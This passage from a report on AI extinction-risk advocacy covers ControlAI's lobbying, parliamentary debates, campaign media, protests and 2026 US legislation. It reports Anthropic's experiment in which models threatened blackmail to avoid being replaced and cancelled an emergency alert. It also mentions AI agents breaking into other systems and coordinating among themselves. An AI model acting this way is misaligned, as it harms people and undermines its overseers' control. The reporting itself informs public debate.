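That is still fast for a British campaign. Of the eight campaigns lgonza compared with ControlAI, the most similar is Zero Hour, which won the support of 246 MPs and peers for a climate bill in five and a half years, or about 45 a year. ControlAI won 93 supporters in sixteen months, or about 70 a year, on a subject many of them had never heard of. But it has not yet changed the law. Friends of the Earth launched its Big Ask campaign in 2005 and persuaded 412 MPs to sign a motion and some 200,000 people to write to their MPs. Britain had a Climate Change Act three and a half years after the launch.

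The group also counts more than 160,000 messages about extinction that about 30,000 constituents sent to American and British lawmakers through its website. Most must have gone to American lawmakers, since lgonza says that British subscribers had sent just over 10,000 emails, and credits these with winning five to ten new supporters. That is at least 1,000 emails per supporter, whereas meetings won about one supporter for every two held. One complaint about Jacob Coxon's resignation was that he gave ordinary readers nothing to do, and the website does give them something.

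### What was said in the House of Lords

ControlAI claims credit for two debates. Both took place, and the peers who opened them thanked the group. In the first, on 8 January, the Conservative Lord Fairfax said he was grateful for ControlAI's support "in preparing this speech", according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes the official record. He asked the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban.

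Fairfax was interested in the subject before ControlAI's campaign began. He told the House that he had first raised it in his twenties, and had done so again two years before his question. The question also cited a warning about autonomous AI from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence service. ControlAI gave practical help to someone who was already convinced, which is useful to a peer without much staff but is a smaller achievement than changing someone's mind.

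Much of the debate was about other things. Baroness Kidron spoke about Britain's dependence on American technology firms, and Baroness Foster about talking teddy bears. Baroness Bennett, a Green, began by saying there was a great deal of hype about human-level AI.

Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, opened the second debate on 29 January by asking for an international moratorium on superintelligence. He compared it to the 14-day limit on human embryo experiments, which Baroness Warnock's committee proposed when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days. Peers' responses varied, according to Parallel Parliament's record. The Bishop of Hereford called a moratorium "the only safe way forward". Baroness Neville-Jones thought it highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko, after talking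 to colleagues at the government's AI Security Institute, thought a moratorium would be unenforceable. He wanted the government to consider forcing companies to open their models to safety testing, which they now do voluntarily.

The government did not change its position. Church Times quotes the minister, Baroness Lloyd, saying that AI must remain "secure and controllable" and that it would be "a driver of national renewal". Debates of this kind end without a vote, so they record a concern but don't measure how many members share it.

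They also put some errors on the record. Fairfax presented Dario Amodei's 10–25% estimate for a civilisation-scale catastrophe as the chance of AI "destroying humanity". In the second debate, Lord Strasburger mixed up two questions from a 2022 survey when he said that most AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Both mistakes made the danger sound greater. A campaign group's briefing may not prevent such mistakes, because the group has less reason than an opponent to look for them.

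### Many backbenchers, few ministers

In September 2026 ControlAI asked its supporters to back stronger demands. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that over 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a bill against building superintelligence in Britain and to use the country's G20 presidency to seek a treaty. The signatories included fifteen former ministers and a former head of the civil service. Fewer signed than the 93 at Westminster who had supported the milder statement by May, as one would expect with a stronger request.

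The government refused. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, ControlAI had drafted the bill itself. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law.

The refusal points to a limit of winning over backbenchers and peers, who make up most of ControlAI's supporters in Parliament. They can secure a debate or embarrass a minister, but they usually can't pass a bill that the government opposes. ControlAI has briefed the prime minister's office, but lgonza counts about one meeting between the group and a minister in the fifteen months to the end of 2025, compared with at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters.

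ControlAI has begun to repeat the process elsewhere. According to Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, its only staff member in Canada previously worked on AI safety in Yoshua Bengio's research group. He has briefed over 135 lawmakers since July 2025, and more than 40 publicly support the group's Canadian statement. That is a lower proportion than in Britain, perhaps because the Canadian campaign asks for a prohibition from the start, or because the statement has been public only since June. The group also says its work led to hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. In the United States, with the equivalent of about one full-time employee, ControlAI had met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices by May 2026.

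### Paying for an audience

The campaign group ControlAI has reached far more people by funding other creators' videos than through its own YouTube channel. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that the channel's videos from 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total. One video that ControlAI paid another creator to make had 1.6 million views, and an episode of the popular science programme SciShow that it sponsored had 1.8 million.

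The group was paying for viewers' existing trust in the presenter, who may not share its view. Hank Green, the author and YouTube star behind SciShow, told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking the idea that AI would kill us was silly, though he took the argument seriously. He had also interviewed critics of AI hype on his personal channel, without sponsorship.

Other programmes support creators for longer. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley gave eight weeks of support to about a dozen experienced video makers, including former climate activists and someone who had made videos about romance novels. During that time, 60% of their posts had to be about AI's effects on society, which could include job losses as well as catastrophe. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about work. The Future of Life Institute runs what it calls a digital media accelerator, which funded 30 projects in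 about its first year. According to its application form, it plans to spend $100,000 a month.

These programmes resemble the Tarbell fellowships for reporters but protect the audience less. An editor who doesn't work for the donor has to approve a Tarbell fellow's story, while many video makers have no editor. All video makers can also see within hours which version of a claim gets more clicks.

### From "blackmail" to "murder"

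Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, told the Berkeley fellows how one of his videos became a hit. The video, about an experiment in which one of Anthropic's chatbots suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown, flopped at first. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's research paper, and the video reached 10 million views.

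The detail probably comes from Anthropic's 2025 report *Agentic Misalignment*. In its main experiment, a model managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose him. In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most of the models tested cancelled it in at least some runs. The executive was fictional, and the researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to protect itself. They called the second scenario extremely contrived.

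The word "murder" therefore had a basis in the research, but the new title still misleads anyone who reads only the title, because it suggests that a machine tried to kill a person. It also emphasizes the scenario that the researchers considered less realistic. Spartz could reply that a video that few people watch informs few people, and that those who click get the full explanation. But YouTube shows the title to many more people than ever watch the video.

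The Inquirer reports no change to the video apart from its title. If nothing else changed, the same evidence reached a far larger audience. The word may not have caused the growth, since YouTube might have started recommending the video for other reasons. But a creator who believes it did will look for the most frightening word he can defend next time too. Spartz has since turned to stories about how a superhuman AI might take over, because storytelling evokes "the most primal caveman emotion".

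Speakers in the House of Lords also mentioned the experiment. Lord Goldsmith correctly said that the attempted blackmail happened in an experiment. The Bishop of Hereford attributed it to "early experimental examples of super AI", but the models were ordinary commercial ones, far short of superintelligence.

### A book and a film

As part of MIRI's turn to the public, Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training instead of designing them part by part, so nobody can choose exactly what a system ends up wanting. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because it helped them survive, but people now also enjoy sweeteners that contain no energy. A superintelligence with similarly unplanned desires, they argue, would have no use for us.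 The middle of the book is a story about an AI called Sable, and at the end they call for an international treaty to control the computer chips that advanced AI needs.

The book reached the *New York Times* bestseller list, and reviewers disagreed sharply about it. *The Guardian*'s reviewer found its argument clear but its conclusion hard to accept. *New Scientist*'s thought it readable but fundamentally mistaken, and the *New York Times*' compared it to a Scientology manual. The title makes a more confident claim than nearly any researcher would in a survey, though readers easily forget that the claim is conditional on someone building superintelligent AI with anything like present methods.

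Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, held up a copy of the book at a hearing with two expert witnesses in December 2025, recorded in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). He said that it had arrived unsolicited and that he had never heard of Yudkowsky. He read out an endorsement from the actor Stephen Fry, who says he wants to stand over political leaders until they have read it, and asked the witnesses how worried they were on a scale of one to ten.

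Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist with the 99.9% estimate, said "Eleven." Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the University of Pennsylvania, said four or five, but urged the committee to keep "listening to the 11s" despite his lower number. When Swayne asked whether he should build a bunker, Yampolskiy told him that bunkers don't help against superintelligence.

By then Swayne had read only the introduction. Three months later he co-sponsored an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order AI systems to shut down in an emergency. It is unclear whether the book influenced him, since he also signed ControlAI's statement at some point and may have been interested already. But the exchange does show that a campaigner can get an argument into a parliamentary record for the price of a book and postage.

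*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, premiered at the Sundance festival in January 2026. Roher, who was about to become a father, asks people who fear AI and people who welcome it what sort of world his child will live in. An "apocaloptimist" takes both the danger and the promise of AI seriously, a view very different from Yudkowsky's. By April the trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube, though many of those viewers will not have bought a ticket to the film. Ladish features prominently in the trailer, and he also appeared with Senator Bernie Sanders in a viral video about superhuman AI.

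### Small protests

Judged by turnout, street protest has been the least successful part of the campaign. PauseAI, which began outside Microsoft's Brussels office in 2023, holds lawful demonstrations and lobbies politicians. Stop AI, a smaller American group, wants a permanent ban on AGI, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices and accepted arrest. About 60 people came to PauseAI's protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025, its largest up to then. In its winter 2025 edition, New Humanist still described activism about AI safety as "almost monastic", with most of it happening at computer screens.

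The magazine suggests that large street protests against AI are hard to organise partly because AI, unlike nuclear weapons or climate change, might lead to a cure for cancer, and few people want to stop something that could save a relative. The risk is also abstract. Opponents of data centres can point to a building and an electricity bill, and they have turned out in many towns, though they have little interest in superintelligence.

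PauseAI's protest in London drew only 60 people, but two months later 60 British parliamentarians signed the group's letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a promise about safety testing. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco for about a month. Reporters came to see him, but none of the AI companies stopped work.

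### One declaration for Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader

The Future of Life Institute instead tried to recruit large organisations that already had members. In January 2026, Max Tegmark invited about 90 people to a Marriott hotel in New Orleans, including church leaders, conservative academics, trade unionists and left-wing organisers. According to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026), they did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room. The institute invited nobody from the AI industry because its staff had noticed that companies tended to dominate such meetings.

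*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the institute published on 4 March, has 33 principles, each approved by at least 94% of those at the meeting. Its endorsers include Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the left-wing consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the American Federation of Teachers and a number of evangelical leaders. A spokesman for the institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that this was the only issue on which Bannon, Nader, Beck and Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". The institute's announcement, *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), does not list Sanders as an endorser, but it does list Progressive Democrats of America, which had urged him to run for president. *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that Sanders spoke at a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington in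 September, shortly before he proposed a ban on AI superintelligence.

The declaration's preamble objects to a "race to replace" people, first as creators, counsellors, caregivers and companions, and then in most jobs and decisions. Neither the preamble nor the principles use the word "extinction". A union can read the preamble as a warning about work, a church can read it as a defence of human dignity, and someone who fears extinction can take "replace" literally. A working version, Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026), attributes the preamble to the institute alone.

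The text still includes the AI safety movement's demands, alongside others about children, privacy and chatbots that pretend to be human. One principle repeats the institute's October 2025 call for a conditional ban on superintelligence almost word for word. Another would forbid systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves or resist a shutdown. Those abilities matter most in Good's and Bostrom's arguments, but the text gives no reason for singling them out. Readers can support these rules because they distrust big companies.

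Randi Weingarten, who leads the teachers' union, helped with the drafting but missed the meeting. She was attracted by the bargaining power. Her union might have pressed lawmakers on child safety by itself, but a coalition of unions, churches and conservatives would make them nervous. The institute gained allies with members in every congressional district.

Because the declaration is so broad, Bannon's signature is good evidence that he wants limits on AI companies but poor evidence that he expects a superintelligence to kill everyone. The length of the list is not very informative either, because alongside the teachers' union it includes a travel blog, a network for research on extraterrestrial intelligence, many of the institute's own employees, and several organisations that appear twice.

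Around the same time, the institute launched an advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", with a budget of up to $8 million. The advertisements ran in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, which were all due to elect a senator in November. The institute is a charity, so it cannot endorse candidates.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

In the spring of 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that an account in the alleged attacker's name on the blogging site Substack had posted about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Several people in the industry, including Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed the inflammatory rhetoric of "doomers".

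Critics had already accused Eliezer Yudkowsky of inviting violence in 2023, when he wrote in *TIME* that governments should be willing to bomb data centres. He replied that he wanted states to enforce a treaty, and that attacks by individuals would achieve nothing. His reply is consistent with the movement's view of the danger. If the problem is a race among many companies and countries, hurting one executive would not stop it and would discredit everyone asking for a treaty.

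PauseAI and Stop AI had both publicly committed to non-violence. In November 2025 Stop AI expelled a co-founder who had allegedly assaulted another member and renounced non-violence, and it told the police it feared for the safety of AI companies' employees. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices.

A post about a book is weak evidence that the book caused an attack, because a disturbed or angry person may look for a text that fits a plan he already has. Lehane's argument is also awkward for OpenAI. If alarming language is to blame, that includes the 2023 statement on extinction, which Altman, the victim, had signed.

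Campaigners still need to consider how dangerous people might respond to their message. They are trying to tell as many people as possible that everyone may soon die and that named companies are responsible. Ladish told the Berkeley fellows that he opens conversations with strangers in bars and airports by saying "I think we might all die". Almost everyone who hears this will do nothing violent. But a message that reaches tens of millions will reach a few people who are already dangerous, and vivid stories about murderous machines offer no guidance on what to do next.

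New Humanist had raised a similar concern months before the attack. It compared the campaign to a moral panic, in which frightened experts push through hasty laws that outlast the fear, and argued that any law on superintelligence should be open to challenge and easy to reverse. It also warned that when law fails, "history suggests the fight moves to the streets". The two concerns conflict, since the more slowly a legislature acts, the longer frightened people have to wait. ControlAI's meetings and form letters at least give them a lawful way to act in the meantime.

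## How governments took up, dropped and returned to the warning

Only governments and legislatures can turn the warning of human extinction from AI into rules that AI companies must obey. Several leaders repeated the warning in 2023, most of them dropped it in 2025, and it returned in 2026, with the US president arguing against it. In all three periods, politicians talked about the danger far more than they legislated on it.

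### 2023 and 2024: speeches, institutes and a veto

When Sam Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023, its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman answered by discussing jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, told the senators that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not yet said what was. Altman then said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world".

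Altman asked for an agency that would license the most capable models, with tests for abilities such as copying themselves out of a company's control. Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published their own licensing plan that September, but Congress never passed it. The Senate also held a series of AI Insight Forums, where it asked technology executives what rules they could accept, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. In the House, a task force of twelve Republicans and twelve Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations, according to NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, but none of these efforts in either chamber required AI companies to do anything.

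Ursula von der Leyen quoted the one-sentence extinction statement to the European Parliament in September 2023 and proposed an international panel on AI, modelled on the UN's climate panel. The EU passed a binding law, the AI Act, the next year. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and its preamble mentions models that copy themselves. But the European Commission had proposed the law in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and most of it deals with ordinary products, such as software that screens job applicants. The warnings may have helped add rules for powerful models to a law already in progress.

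Rishi Sunak did more to promote the warning than any other head of government. He read the statement aloud in a speech in October 2023, but also said that people needn't lose sleep over the risk yet. A week later he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or not. The declaration mentions problems of control but not extinction, and it is not legally binding.

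Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute that autumn, and other countries followed. The institutes hired researchers to test models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release. This gave governments their own expertise, so ministers no longer had to rely on what the companies told them. But companies gave the institutes access voluntarily, and the institutes had no power to demand a model or stop its release.

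President Biden's executive order of October 2023 went further, using the Defense Production Act to make companies tell the government about their largest training runs and share the results of safety tests. Its definition of a dangerous model included models that could escape human oversight by deceiving people. This was the closest the federal government came to a binding rule based on the warning, though it required companies only to report dangers.

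California then tried to require more than reports. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models that cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors, and be able to shut a model down completely. The bill's "critical harms" included mass casualties and attacks causing at least $500 million in damage.

Both houses passed the bill in August 2024, despite opposition from several large AI companies and eight of California's Democrats in Congress, including Ro Khanna. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. That argument supports a broader law better than it supports having no law, and Newsom asked a group of academics to help him work out a replacement.

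### 2025: "AI opportunity"

France called its February 2025 meeting in Paris the AI Action Summit, where Britain had called its own the AI Safety Summit. US Vice President JD Vance told the Paris audience that he was "not here this morning to talk about AI safety" but about AI opportunity. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration. Vance objected to international regulation in general. The British government complained that the text was vague about how countries would govern AI and contained too little about national security.

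Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it. Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a list of priorities that included cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. Both changes shifted the emphasis from what AI might do by itself to what hostile people might do with it.

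By early 2025, most of the politicians who had backed the warning had left office. Sunak lost an election in July 2024, and Biden left the White House in January 2025. That month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, which made the race between the two countries look much closer. Mike Kuiken was a member of a congressional commission on China that wanted a national programme to build AGI. In an interview with Axios (2025), he acknowledged that AGI carried risks but said he would "rather have the United States government with this capability" than China's.

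The retreat was only partial, despite the new names. The British institute went on studying loss of control and funding alignment research. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal that would have blocked most state laws on AI for ten years. On 29 September, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it bars them from retaliating against whistleblowers. It doesn't require a shutdown switch or make companies meet a safety standard set by the state, but it is a binding law that names loss of control as a danger.

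Some members of Congress also grew more worried that summer. At a House hearing in June on why American AI must lead, the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of a "rogue AI army", according to *Congress asks better questions*. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes him demanding that nobody release AI, American or Chinese, "until we know it's safe". Another Democrat, Jill Tokuda, took a witness's testimony to mean that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats. According to the newsletter, such a discussion would have been unthinkable only months earlier. Krishnamoorthi promised an AGI Safety Act, which did not become law either.

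### A search of what Congress had said

*What Washington says about AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried to cover the views of all 535 members of Congress. The survey, which cost about $300, used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search the web for each member's public statements on AI. A second model, GPT-4o, then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk, and how much they cared about competition with China.

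Roughly 20 members of Congress took AGI seriously. The search found no substantial statement on AI from 151 others, about 28% of the total. Party had little to do with whether a member took AGI seriously. Most of those with the highest scores for existential risk were Democrats, though the author admits the graph looks mostly like noise. The most conservative members were more likely to talk about AI only as a race with China.

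The figure of 20 counts members who took AGI seriously, whether or not they feared it. Of the 21 members the post names and describes, 11 were clearly concerned about safety, seven cared only or mainly about beating China, and three were in between. Two of the 11, Hawley and Nathaniel Moran of Texas, were Republicans.

Some of the evidence is also thin. Eric Burlison of Missouri is on the list for saying that AI will probably be among the century's most consequential technologies, a claim many people who have never thought about AGI would accept. The entry for Dan Crenshaw of Texas cites only a 2023 podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The figure of 151 doesn't prove silence either, because a search can miss a remark in a local newspaper or a committee room. The author checked many of the quotations and a sample of the scores, but calls the results noisy and subjective.

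Anusha Mathur's 2026 survey for NOTUS relied on human judgement and seems to contradict the post. Of the 256 members she found enough material to sort, nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. But the survey covered AI policy as a whole, including privacy, jobs and data centres, and members can disagree about those issues without holding any view on superintelligence. Mathur also let members object to her labels. About a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed", often after a worried call from their press staff, so the survey partly measures how politicians want to be seen.

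Neither count covers the reaction to Coxon's resignation. The latest dated remark in the LessWrong post is from July 2025, so its figures are useful mainly as a baseline for how few members had committed themselves before the subject got heavy news coverage.

### Bernie Sanders asks for a ban

The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026, but the British government did not change its policy. In Washington, the warning's main advocate was Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont. On 25 February he told the Senate that some very knowledgeable people feared that "what was once seen as science fiction could soon become a reality". Later in the speech he admitted that it might sound like science fiction, but cited Geoffrey Hinton's view that people could really lose control (Congressional Record, 2026).

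Sanders spent a small part of the speech on extinction and much more of it on lost jobs, billionaires, lonely teenagers and electricity. He ended by promising a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres. That demand can unite people with different concerns, because a moratorium would slow AI down whatever their reasons for supporting it.

In August, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents, Sanders (2026) went further and wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, quoting their companies' promises. OpenAI, for example, had said it would "halt further development" if its models reached a "critical" level of capability before it had strong safeguards. Sanders announced that the time to halt had come. As evidence he cited the break-ins, the use of AI to create new viruses, and a remark by Trump's CIA director that AI models were "almost like a doomsday device". The letter's weakness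 is that each company had kept the right to decide when its own threshold had been crossed.

On 3 September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The announcement came five days before Jacob Coxon's post, so the post can't have prompted it. The press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders relied on the break-ins instead, and quoted messages between OpenAI's agents, including "We should obey collective".

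Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, summarise what the law would do:

- Nobody could develop or deploy a superintelligence, on pain of up to 20 years in prison for a person and the "corporate death penalty" for a company.
- Development of advanced AI would pause until a new cabinet-level department had written safety rules.
- The department would watch over advanced systems, have dangerous abilities removed, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.
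- The United States would seek agreements to prevent superintelligence everywhere else.

The bill's definition is much broader than its title. It covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that a developer could easily modify to do so. That would include AGI as well as superintelligence. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its model Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as AGI. A court could then have to decide whether the ban applied to a product already on sale. Roll Call reports that the bill also bans systems with "precursor" abilities, including the ability to deceive humans, which existing models already have. Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI, but how much it banned would depend greatly on how the new department interpreted these terms.

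The bill drew support from inside the companies. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome on the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that also fears superintelligence, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but wanted a more measured approach.

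### Congress after 8 September

Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, counted dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, who called for urgent action within three days of Coxon's post. The Florida Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session. Khanna, a Democrat from Silicon Valley who had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier, now proposed that the government certify new models and that companies face criminal penalties. Other members were unmoved. The senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of the people who make them.

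Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, said he was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, on a bill about "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that sources thought this was the only bill with a chance before 2027. Cruz was replying to Coxon's warning that AI might escape control, but his promise concerned weapons, a danger that Republicans can treat as an ordinary national security issue.

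The draft built on a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus* (LaCasse, 2026) attributes the draft largely to Coxon's resignation. The resignation gave the existing draft a sudden push but can't have been its origin, because companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the text by the morning of 10 September, less than two days after the post.

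Reuters reported that the bill under negotiation in the Senate would require companies to demonstrate reasonable precautions against harm (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). It would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state laws on AI (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The override was a serious obstacle. Companies prefer one national rule, but almost all the binding rules in the United States were state laws, so a weak federal law could leave the country with less regulation than before. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, opposed an override unless the federal standard was strong.

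Several other proposals were competing for the same few days of debate. None of them had become law by early December.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | What it would do | Last reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI, create a new department | Unveiled on 23 September |
| Senate Commerce draft | Klobuchar, Cruz, Thune | Require precautions, let the government block models, override state laws | Talks at a standstill on 29 September |
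| House framework bill | Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan | Make large developers publish safety frameworks, override state laws on AI development for three years | Introduced, without enough support for a vote |
| Federal testing programme | Hawley, Blumenthal | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI, including for loss of control | Sponsors pressing for a vote on 15 September |
| Kill-switch bill | Ted Lieu, Moran | Require a shutdown switch and let the government order its use | Introduced, without enough support for a vote |
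| Company kill-switch bill | John Kennedy | Require a shutdown switch that companies control | Kennedy planned to seek passage without a vote on 16 September |

Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, chose unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection can block. He told Semafor that anything more ambitious "would be impossible" before the November midterm elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

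Also on 16 September, Sanders arranged a private one-hour briefing for senators of both parties. He invited Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He invited nobody from the AI companies, whereas at the forums of 2023 executives had explained the technology to senators. Cotra could describe an incident that had already happened, which is easier for a sceptical senator to assess than a forecast. But Tegmark runs a campaign against superintelligence and Hinton is its most famous supporter, so senators had to look elsewhere for the opposing case.

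Hawley instead opened an inquiry into OpenAI's part in the attack and gave Altman until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Republican leaders showed much less urgency. The House had four working days left before the election, and the Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. He thought companies could slow down by themselves if they wanted to, but did not address their explanation that none of them dared to do it alone.

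On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar admitted that they were stuck. The only bill with a chance of passing had lost that chance in three weeks. Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement, so the committee could not take up the bill until the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quotes him as saying he was "frustrated by that".

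### A hoax and a "morally binding" pact

President Trump rejected the warning more firmly as it spread. On 10 September a reporter asked whether he had any concerns about AI leading to human extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said, adding that he was worried about losing to China, which he thought was about a year behind (Business Standard, *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction*, 2026). Four days later he wrote on his social network that the idea of AI taking over or wiping out humanity was "a HOAX", and compared it to the investigation into his campaign's ties with Russia. Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026) also reports his view that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

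Some Republicans disagreed in public. Senator Thom Tillis, who was retiring and had little to fear from Trump, rejected the word "hoax", though he too wanted the industry to take the lead in setting rules.

On the morning of 29 September, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. He then had lunch with AI industry leaders, including Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and afterwards announced a voluntary agreement. He told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI*). The companies promised to find and fix faults in their systems, work with independent auditors, and stop their AI from breaking into other systems. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and proposed a ten-member board to oversee safety (Kumar, 2026, *Trump's AI summit*).

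The pact is hard to reconcile with the word "hoax". A promise to stop AI agents from hacking other people's computers makes sense only if they might do it without being asked, which is loss of control on a small scale. Trump treated this as a real fault that companies should fix, while denying that it could ever grow into something worse. But breaking the pact is not illegal, and the board can't check whether companies comply because it has no members.

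Trump also signed an executive order telling government departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. The order binds the departments, so it has more legal force than the safety pact. The new name may blur a useful distinction in the debate. Sanders wants to ban superintelligence because it doesn't exist yet and might be uncontrollable, but the federal government now uses nearly the same name for existing software, such as a tool that helps people find a passport form.

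### Brussels, New York and Beijing

That same month, ahead of a meeting between Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the European Commission called for global rules on AI (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). The EU already had its own AI law, and OpenAI had used the EU's incident reporting procedure after OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki. But Europeans were debating how much of that law to keep. At the United Nations, the human rights chief, Volker Türk, spoke of "unprecedented risks", and the Security Council scheduled a meeting on AI. Trump told the General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" the technology. A global agreement without the United States would leave out most of the leading developers, the companies it was mainly meant to cover.

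Trump claimed that Xi had promised to do nothing to stand in AI's way. But Chinese officials were worried about AI, though more about rivals using it than about machines escaping control. On 13 September, according to Geo News, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition". He warned that foreign powers could use it against China, and named two American models with advanced hacking abilities.

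### What let the warning through and what blocked it

Politicians took up the warning fastest when an event had made it urgent, someone in office wanted to sponsor it, and a text was ready to use. All three conditions held for Sunak in 2023, when ChatGPT was in the news, he had a summit to promote, and the warning was available in a sentence short enough to read aloud. In September 2026, Lieu could start promoting his kill-switch bill within days of Coxon's post because he and Moran had already written the bill.

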